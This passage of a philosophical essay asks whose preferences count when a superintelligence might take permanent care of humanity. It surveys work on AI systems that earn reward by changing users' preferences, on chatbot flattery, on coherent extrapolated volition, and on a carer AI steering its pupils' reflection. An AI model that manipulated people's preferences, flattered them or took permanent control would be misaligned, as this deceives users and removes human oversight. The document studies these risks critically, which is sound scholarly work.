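| None | More than 1/3 |
| Halve today's values, to 5 and 2 | More than 1/2 |
| Double today's values, to 20 and 8 | More than 1/5 |
| Raise the cared-for descendants' value from 12 to 30 | More than 7/9 |

The starting point of a scale can matter as well as its units. Today's people rate both options, and only the gap between their ratings counts, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. But the cared-for descendants rate only one option and a different group rates the other, so adding 5 to the descendants' rating makes a large difference. To compare the two groups' ratings, we would therefore have to know that a 9 from people who govern themselves means the same as a 9 from people who don't.

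Pettigrew considers several ways to put people on a common scale. One is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's best possible outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. Its drawback is that it favours people who want very little, since they easily come close to their best outcome. If care made people's wants more modest, this would count as a success under the zero-one rule, even though Elster warned about exactly this.

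He prefers what he calls the matching intervals solution, which roughly means finding a difference in value that two selves feel equally strongly and using it as a common unit. Suppose we had reason to think that losing a close friend would be equally bad for people today and for both groups of descendants. If the loss took 8 points off a life on today's scale and 4 points on the descendants' scale, we would double the descendants' numbers. Self-authorship would then win only if people today got more than half the weight.

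This works well when most of what someone cares about stays the same, as it usually does after a career change. After five generations of care, we might struggle to name a loss that we could safely assume people felt as strongly as we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult even within one life. But we can't refuse to make them, because then we couldn't say how much later preferences matter.

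The last row of the table shows a further problem. If cared-for descendants valued their lives at 30, care would win unless people today had more than seven ninths of the weight. A superintelligence could therefore override almost any objection from people today by making their descendants extremely easy to please.

### An AI that changes the preferences it serves

Recommendation systems already raise this problem on a small scale. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's observation that a system can improve its predictions of what people like by changing what they like. If a film service keeps recommending thrillers to someone who only moderately enjoys them, she may watch so many that she grows fond of them, and the recommendations will then match her tastes.

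Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI researchers often describe a task as a series of situations. In each one, the system acts, its action leads to a new situation, and it receives a reward based on how good the result is. The reward function that sets these rewards normally stays fixed. In their model, the reward depends on a person's current state of mind, including her preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions can change that state of mind. The system can then earn more reward either by improving the person's situation or by changing how she judges it.

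Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he values that at −100, but he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each later showing at 100. The system should never show Bob conspiracy theories if his original standards count, and always should if his later ones do. The researchers call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every set of standards the person could come to have.

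Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI system. We can apply these objectives to a cared-for humanity in an example with invented numbers. People with today's standards value each generation of self-authorship at 10 and each generation of care at 4, while people raised in care value self-authorship at 3 and care at 12. People's standards change after one generation of care and otherwise stay the same.

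| Objective | Whose standards it uses | Result in the care case |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each generation's own, at the time | Care, if the plan covers at least five generations |
| Final reward | The last generation's, for every generation | Care from the start |
| Initial reward | Today's, for every generation | Self-authorship for good |
| Natural shifts reward | Those that people would have had without the AI | Self-authorship, unless people would have come to want care anyway |
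| Constrained real-time reward | Each generation's own, but the AI may not alter how standards develop | Self-authorship |
| Myopic reward | Those of people now, looking only at the next step | Self-authorship, unless care arrives in steps that each seem pleasant |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Whatever that set favours |
| ParetoUD | Every set that people could come to hold, each with a veto | Self-authorship, plus any help that every set welcomes |

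Real-time reward lets every generation judge its own life, which may make it sound the fairest. Over five generations, self-authorship scores 50. Care scores 4 in the first generation and 12 in each of the next four, for a total of 52. The system would therefore choose care, accepting one unhappy generation to produce contented ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of standards and no way to return to the first. If changed people would be more satisfied on average than unchanged people could be, real-time reward favours changing them, provided the plan is long enough.

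Final reward is worse in this respect, since it ignores the first generation's unhappiness altogether. It also resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. A system that followed only the later verdict would have the same incentive to flatter, on a much larger scale.

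Initial reward locks in whatever standards came first, although it appears to remove the incentive. If humanity began under care, a system optimizing initial reward would keep it there and steer any dissenters back. Initial reward can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. By Derek's initial standards, the system should turn him into a poet and keep him writing.

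Natural shifts reward avoids freezing people's standards by letting them develop as they would have without the AI. But nobody can say what people in 2200 would have wanted in a world without AI, and their standards might not have been good. Constrained real-time reward uses the same baseline and adds a ban on influence. The ban would rule out care and probably also curing cancer, since people who expect to live to a hundred want different things from people who don't. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it doesn't allow the system to do anything.

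A myopic system doesn't look far enough ahead to plan how to change people over several generations, but it can still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people at first and leaves them disillusioned later. A society that drifts into being cared for, one pleasant step at a time, could change in much the same way.

Privileged reward works if someone has already identified the right standards. One candidate is what people would want under idealized reflection, but for a humanity cared for by superintelligence, the dispute is over which standards are right.

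Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD, which allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good, by every set of standards, as what would happen if the system did nothing. This would rule out care by a superintelligence, because it is worse than inaction by today's standards. A superintelligence that supplied new medicines and left the large decisions to people might be welcome by both today's standards and later ones. That result is attractive, but ParetoUD counts every set of standards that people could be brought to hold, including sets that only an AI could produce. If a system could turn people into fanatics who hated medicine, the rule could forbid it to supply a vaccine, even if no such fanatics ever existed.

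Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their very simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. Their model also can't directly represent what people think about how their values change. Someone today might not mind her descendants preferring care if they had thought it through, but mind very much if the superintelligence had trained them to prefer it.

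Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing Bob's story without changing the numbers can make the same influence look desirable. If he starts out hating music lessons and comes to love them, his later enthusiasm seems a good reason to have started. So even a complete record of how satisfied people were at each time would not be enough to determine whether they had been educated or manipulated.

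### From preferences to the way they change

Later work has mostly been about which changes in preference are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose answers to moral questions changed over several sessions. Some of them became more consistent and took fewer features of each scenario into account. An AI should follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier ones if they had stopped thinking carefully. We can't tell which happened from the answers alone, and we would have the same difficulty with descendants who gave short, confident answers about why they preferred care.

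Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks what a personal AI adviser should do when its user's values change. It could "drop anchor" and stick to her original values, or "chase the horizon" and follow her current ones. Lang thinks it should reason with her instead. The adviser would keep separate models of what she is like and who she wants to be, point out where they conflict, and ask whether she has changed her mind or merely given in to temptation. It would resist a radical change of course unless she had a comparably strong justification, such as a transformative experience.

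This is sensible advice for a tool that people choose to use and can compare with other sources. People born into care would have no earlier values for the adviser to remind them of. The superintelligence, or something it controlled, would also decide whether their justification was good enough.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers should govern how preferences develop over time instead of satisfying the ones people have at a given moment. People's values should remain coherent, well informed, and resistant to manipulation, and people should approve of them on reflection. These conditions would rule out some of the worst ways of producing contentment. But people who started with different values could each develop them coherently, approve of the result, and still disagree about care. The approval condition also leaves open whether the earlier or the later people must approve.

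Even a superintelligence could not determine whose standards should count just by measuring satisfaction. Villiger argues that AI can't make a transformative choice rational, even if it draws the correct conclusions from all the available data, because the data it would need about the value of the new life don't exist. After several generations of care, there would be plenty of data about how people felt, but we could not learn from them how much weight those feelings should have against ours.

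### Keeping a way back

If nobody can say whose standards should count, it may be better to avoid choices that require an answer. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit argued that decision theory works mainly for middle-sized decisions and that big, self-transforming ones need separate treatment. She later advised people who can't work out which option is best, but can still act reasonably, to take small steps and keep a way out. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes a similar strategy, called testing the waters.

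The strongest reason for following this advice is that keeping control today lets later generations choose care, while accepting care with no return stops them from choosing self-authorship. Someone who doesn't know how much weight to give each generation's standards therefore has a reason to leave the choice open, so that later people can use their own.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a similar argument about prison, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In her view, judges should consider the evidence about a person, and they know that people often change profoundly in prison. A life sentence without parole prevents courts from considering anything they might later learn about the prisoner. Permanently handing power to a superintelligence would likewise prevent people from acting on what they later learned about it and about themselves.

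A way back would take work to maintain. The superintelligence's authority could lapse every twenty years unless people voted to renew it. Contented people would probably renew it every time, and the vote might become a formality, so they would also need to keep making some important decisions themselves, and keep learning how. They would sometimes decide badly; if an elected council ran a region's hospitals, some patients might die whom the superintelligence would have saved. People might also be less content if they knew they could go back, as patients with reversible colostomies seem to have been compared with patients whose colostomies were permanent.

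We can add these costs to the invented example from earlier. Suppose that keeping a way back lowers the cared-for descendants' value from 12 to 11, but raises the value that people today give to care from 4 to 7. Reversible care then scores

7p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 4p

Reversible care beats permanent care if people today have more than a quarter of the weight, and it beats self-authorship if they have less than two fifths, so between those weights it is the best of the three. That range is fairly narrow, but it includes the weight at which permanent care and self-authorship tie, so a compromise is most useful where the dispute is closest.

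The advice also favours people today. It starts from self-authorship and allows care only gradually, as evidence supports it, although someone born into care could just as reasonably want the reverse. Delay can also have irreversible effects. If a superintelligence's cures came only with its care, many patients whom it could have saved would die during thirty years of careful steps.

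## Would idealized reflection settle the matter?

Two groups that can't agree on whose standards to use might still agree to accept whatever they would both want after thinking it through. Someone who knew all the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning would hold neither side's false beliefs, and the hope is that she would also know which life to recommend.

### Advice from a better-informed self

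Getting what she wants can be bad for a person when she is mistaken about the facts. In an example from a 2013 article on idealized preferences by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88, she wants to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is water, but it is bleach. We could ask instead what she would want if she knew the facts, but her informed self may have tastes that she doesn't share. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems, which gives the labourer himself no reason to spend his evenings on them.

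In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his theory, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want, given his actual situation. An adviser who loved theorems could still see that the labourer would be better off with shorter hours and a garden.

Terlazzo relies on this theory in the case of the would-be lawyer who became a mason. The adviser has to base advice on what the actual person can still become. The mason can't be eighteen again, so even a fully informed adviser, who knows that she took up masonry only for lack of options, will tell her to remain a mason. Knowing where her preference came from doesn't remove the reason to satisfy it.

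Two advisers could know exactly the same facts and still recommend different things. One might recommend continued care to a woman whose family has lived under a superintelligence's care for five generations, since much else that she values may depend on it. The other might recommend self-authorship to someone alive today who cares strongly about who decides humanity's future. The advisers would not contradict each other, because each is advising a different person with different values.

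Railton's theory concerns what is good for a given person, but a generation choosing between self-authorship and care is partly choosing which people will exist. The two advisers can't help with that part of the choice, because each starts from a person one of the arrangements has already formed. Their advice also depends on how much that person can still change. The more care made people unable to live any other way, the more firmly an adviser would have to recommend it.

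Shemmer also objects that Railton doesn't say what standards the adviser should apply. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but only because he would like a clean path. An informed self might likewise want things for the actual person that serve its own goals. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for the person, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

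Shemmer instead requires that the adviser be able to justify the advice, at least to someone whom the person has good reason to trust. In his example, an informed self converts to a religion that the facts permit but don't require. It would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert too, so the informed self can't justifiably want him to. Suppose an adviser to a cared-for man tries self-government while gathering information, and falls in love with it. Unless the facts require that love, she shouldn't urge self-government on him. Likewise, if an adviser to someone living today tries care and never wants to leave, she shouldn't urge care on that person unless the facts require her preference. Each group would stay roughly where it started. Shemmer concludes that his version of the theory clashes with what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

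### Knowing both lives at once

Perhaps the advisers disagree because they don't yet know enough. If some things about a life can be learned only by living it, as Paul argues, then knowing every fact that can be learned by reading may not be full information. We have to decide whether full information includes lived experience.

There is a good reason to count it. David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. People charge a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the purpose of idealization is to make a person's desires respond to what the options are really like. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best have her cleanse her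 palate between flavours so that she tastes each one on its own. An adviser who had never experienced one of the two lives would lack the response to it that Sobel thinks idealization should provide.

But tasting ice cream barely changes the taster, whereas living a life may change her a great deal. Norlin (1995), reviewing work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, illustrates Rosati's point with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first and obtuse to appreciate the second. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Similarly, someone may have to not mind who decides in order to enjoy being cared for as the descendants do, but she has to mind in order to value self-authorship as people do today.

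In 1994 Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. He doubted this would work, because remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might be so used to her own powers that she would think ordinary people would be better off dead.

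Several philosophers have replied to Sobel, and Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* collects their arguments. The best of these arguments lower the standard the adviser must meet. Sobel seems to assume that she must never make a mistake, but Stephen Campbell suggests that she could compare lives two at a time, as people do with ice cream, and produce a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. A reader commenting on Gwern's summary argued more bluntly that anyone can judge that Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, has a better day than Bob, who is beaten up by angry baboons.

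This preserves the idea of an adviser, but the baboon example involves an easy comparison. A life of being cared for and a life of self-authorship may both be fairly good, so a rough ranking could put either first. Another reader proposed that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. Neither the ancestors nor the descendants would then be making a mistake, but this wouldn't help anyone who had to choose.

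Muehlhauser and crazy88 avoid the need for a single mind that knows every life. They imagine a parliament of versions of the same person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and make trades. They propose it only as a way to find out what someone values, so some errors that would invalidate a definition are acceptable. They admit that no member would have lived all the lives under comparison, and that if most of the possible versions were insane, choosing members at random would produce a mostly insane parliament. A parliament voting on care by a superintelligence would also need a rule for how many seats go to versions who grew up under that care. If those versions held sixty of a hundred seats, they could probably win every vote, so allocating seats brings back the problem of how to weight different selves.

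The alternative is to exclude lived experience from full information. Norlin suggests that full information could mean only what a person is capable of knowing. An adviser to someone today would then know everything about care that a person can learn without having lived under it. Another of Sobel's critics, Anton Tupa, thinks such factual knowledge is enough to judge a life, and if he is right, the adviser lacks nothing important. But the descendants' main claim is that living under care has taught them something that can't be learned any other way. Defining information to exclude this rejects their claim without examining it. It would also prevent an adviser to the descendants from learning what it is like to live in a world that people run.

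Rosati also worries that even if a perfect adviser is possible, people may not care what the adviser thinks. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers a related argument of Rosati's by pointing out that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. Someone who wants to be braver already has a reason to listen to a braver version of herself. This reply works only for cared-for people who still admire those who govern themselves.

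### No neutral way to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess had been that something like idealized reflection makes things valuable. He came to doubt that it could do what people hoped, because there are many ways to idealize someone and it is hard to say which one counts. On the view he was examining, a person should value whatever the right kind of reflection would lead them to value, and there is no independent truth about value. So nobody can choose between methods of reflection by checking which is most accurate.

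Carlsmith considers three ways to choose. The first is to look for a method that can be justified by the facts alone, such as giving people full information. But if people can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts they have now, it is unclear why more facts would help. The order in which they learn things may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think it opened their eyes, while everyone else considers it a kind of brainwashing. A brilliant memoir of life under a superintelligence's care might similarly change people who had always wanted to govern themselves, and we couldn't say whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

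Or people might choose the method they trust now. But they may be torn about this as well, and choosing this way treats their present views on how to think as beyond criticism. The two groups might also trust different methods. People today might favour open argument among equals, followed by a vote, while people raised in care might favour a long private conversation with the superintelligence, which has helped them with every other hard decision. I expect each method would suit the people who chose it.

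The remaining possibility is to use the method people would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one the best voting system would select. Requiring a method to approve of itself doesn't help much, because someone who brainwashed you into loving paperclips could also brainwash you into being grateful for it. Carlsmith tries adding copies of himself who review each step for a thousand years, but other copies could always check their work.

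He also worries about where a great deal of reflection might lead. He pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal in terms Carlsmith would understand, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Although the being grew out of his own mind, Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe it.

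The choice of reflection method wouldn't matter much if every reasonable method gave similar results. Carlsmith thinks some conclusions probably hold whichever method is used. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. But plenty of sensible people might end up on either side of whether to be cared for by a superintelligence, so the choice of method could decide the result.

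Carlsmith suggests treating idealized selves as advisers whom people may consult and then overrule. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and work towards another ideal. In his view, people partly create who they are by making such choices, and no fact about what they would choose under other conditions settles the matter for them. He admits he hasn't fully worked this view out, including how such a choice avoids being arbitrary.

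If Carlsmith is right, people today could reasonably turn down care even after learning that their idealized selves would welcome it, and their descendants could reasonably keep it after learning the opposite. His view requires people to choose for themselves, but it isn't an argument for self-authorship, because a person settling what she values might settle on letting someone else govern. It does count against a superintelligence that predicts what people would conclude after a thousand years of thought and acts on the prediction without asking them, because even an accurate prediction would be only one more thing for them to take into account.

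### Growing up together

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known plan for having an AI act on such a prediction, proposed that the first superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, since people might use it to choose a quite different arrangement.

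The clause about growing up reflects the fact that people don't develop alone. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's prediction of what someone would become to include the conversations and social pressures that make people kinder, rather than assume she made all her decisions in a padded cell. The prediction might leave out influences nobody would want to count, such as the most appealing trash television.

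A cared-for humanity could claim to have met this condition. Its members would have grown up together for generations, in better health than we enjoy and with more time to talk. The clause doesn't require them to have governed anything. However, growing up usually includes taking over decisions from the people who looked after you. Yudkowsky likewise expected that as people became wiser, their actual votes would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, until voting could settle matters directly. He also thought it an advantage of his plan that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god, even a humane one. If each generation made fewer large decisions than the last, humanity would not be growing up in this sense.

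Someone who favors such care could reply that this builds self-authorship into the meaning of maturity. Perhaps a mature person knows what to leave to others, as most adults leave surgery to surgeons. Yudkowsky's formula can't settle the disagreement, because under it the AI must also interpret people's wishes as they would want them interpreted. People raised in care would presumably want the AI to count their upbringing as growing up.

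Other parts of the plan are more useful here. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide:

- *Spread* means that the AI can't predict what people would want.
- *Muddle* means that their wishes contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* means that it would be hard to explain the wish to people as they are now.

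If each way of life makes people want it, we have the banana problem in reverse. People would be satisfied with whichever they got, so there would be no muddle, but a lot of spread until somebody chose. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open in such cases and wait for humanity to decide.

Yudkowsky also thought that distance should weaken a reason to do something more than a reason to prevent something. Suppose our unimaginably distant selves would probably adore cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He wouldn't press cheesecake on people now, but he would stop them from destroying it all. Similarly, if our distant selves would like being cared for, that would be a poor reason to impose care on people today, but a better reason not to rule it out forever. Before finishing the paper, he came to doubt that the initial design should include rules like this one, since they might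 make later improvements too hard to adopt.

The result could also depend on when someone switched the system on, because it would start from the people alive at the time. Now, it would have to take account of billions of people who want freedom, while after a century of care it would start from people who had never missed it. Yudkowsky considers humanity's future lost in *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard other things people love, such as liberty. But an AI that did serve everything people loved would have no reason to protect liberty for people who had stopped loving it, unless it also gave weight to those who came before them.

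### Reflecting with the carer's help

If cared-for people decided to think hard about their way of life, most would ask the superintelligence for help. It would be the best teacher they had ever known and have the most complete records of life before care. It would also have helped raise everyone who asked.

Even if the superintelligence never lies to its pupils, it has to decide what to tell them first, which examples to describe vividly, and when they have heard enough. One class might begin with the wars that self-governing countries fought, and another with how such countries abolished slavery. If Carlsmith is right about order, the two classes could end the year with different views despite having covered the same material. A superintelligence that understood its pupils would foresee this, so it could hardly avoid influencing the result.

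One possible test for improper influence, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. To apply it, we could have the superintelligence argue for care with one randomly chosen group and for self-authorship with another. If 90% of each group agreed with it, their agreement would be evidence only of its skill. If 90% agreed when it argued for care but only 30% when it argued for self-authorship, content would matter, although the difference might only reflect people's prior beliefs.

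Carlsmith points out that the test has limits. People become attached to their home town whichever town it is, and few would call that tampering. The novel that makes people egoists works because of its content, but some readers would still think it had tampered with them. The superintelligence would also have to argue equally well for both sides, and people would have to take its word that it had.

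Shemmer's requirement that advice be justifiable to someone the person reasonably trusts is weaker here than it looks, because almost everybody in a cared-for humanity would name the superintelligence, or a teacher it had taught, as the one they trust. The requirement would be stronger if people could turn to someone the superintelligence hadn't shaped, such as a community that had always governed itself or an AI system that other people had built and trained separately.

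Yudkowsky considered having a human "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve it or stop it, but he saw that this might give the past a veto over the future. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and even many abolitionists might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea. It would be hard to find a judge whose upbringing didn't affect the verdict. One from our time might reject care out of similar shock, while one raised in care would probably see nothing to object to.

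People today would also have this problem to some extent, because they would need an AI's help to work out what they would want after centuries of reflection. But they could check at least some of what it told them against their own memories and the views of people who distrusted it. This protection would fade as the people alive today died and the AI taught their grandchildren.

### Would different starting points converge?

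The split between the two groups would matter much less if reflection eventually led them to agree. Yudkowsky sees some hope of this because human beings share a complicated emotional psychology, so much of what moves one person will move another. He also thinks people's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. Slavery once seemed normal to people who lived with it, and more thought and argument might similarly expose mistakes both groups are making now.

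Moral history is weaker evidence than it seems, because we judge moral change by the standards it produced. Someone from 1800 might have called the same change decline. We also have only one history, in which societies traded with, conquered and learned from each other, so we can't tell whether they would have reached the same views separately, through reflection alone. And a superintelligence that had raised several generations might have altered some of the emotions that people across societies have always shared.

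Even if reflection brought the groups closer together, they might never meet. Suppose people today rate self-authorship at 80 out of 100, while cared-for people rate it at 20. In every round of reflection, each group moves a tenth of the way towards the rating that its own standards of good reasoning would finally support:

new rating = old rating + 0.1 × (final rating − old rating)

If both groups are moving toward the same rating, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to about 7 after twenty rounds. If people today are moving toward 70 and cared-for people toward 30, the gap shrinks to about 42 and never falls below 40. The groups move closer in every round in both cases, so early convergence doesn't show that they will eventually agree.

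Carlsmith guesses that where people end up after reflection is fairly sensitive to where they start. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticises coherent extrapolated volition for making strong assumptions about convergence, but Yudkowsky wanted the system to stop visibly and safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. He also accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and didn't mind which one humanity got as long as it was a nice place to live. That attitude suits a choice between two pleasant futures, but it doesn't help people who disagree about whether a future without self-authorship is nice enough.

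The groups might agree that they are uncertain more easily than they would agree on an answer. *Whose expected value?* discusses a principle on which people should match their expectations to their best guess about what an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would expect. Someone who followed it would ask how good care would seem to a mind that had considered vastly more possibilities, rather than how good it seems to her. The essay suggests that doing this consistently might make people far less certain about the effects of their actions. Both groups could then admit that they might be wrong about how the other life would turn out. But the principle concerns beliefs, and people equally unsure of the facts could still care about different things. The essay also cites Carlsmith's argument that there is probably no single privileged way to reflect, which makes it harder to say whose expectations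 everyone should try to guess.

People are more likely to agree on what to avoid. Carlsmith notes that people who can't agree on a voting procedure can still unanimously reject one that would make everybody lose horribly. Informed versions of both groups would probably reject a superintelligence that lied about how well it was governing, because each would want to know if its own choice had been a mistake. They could still disagree about whether governing is worth the trouble.
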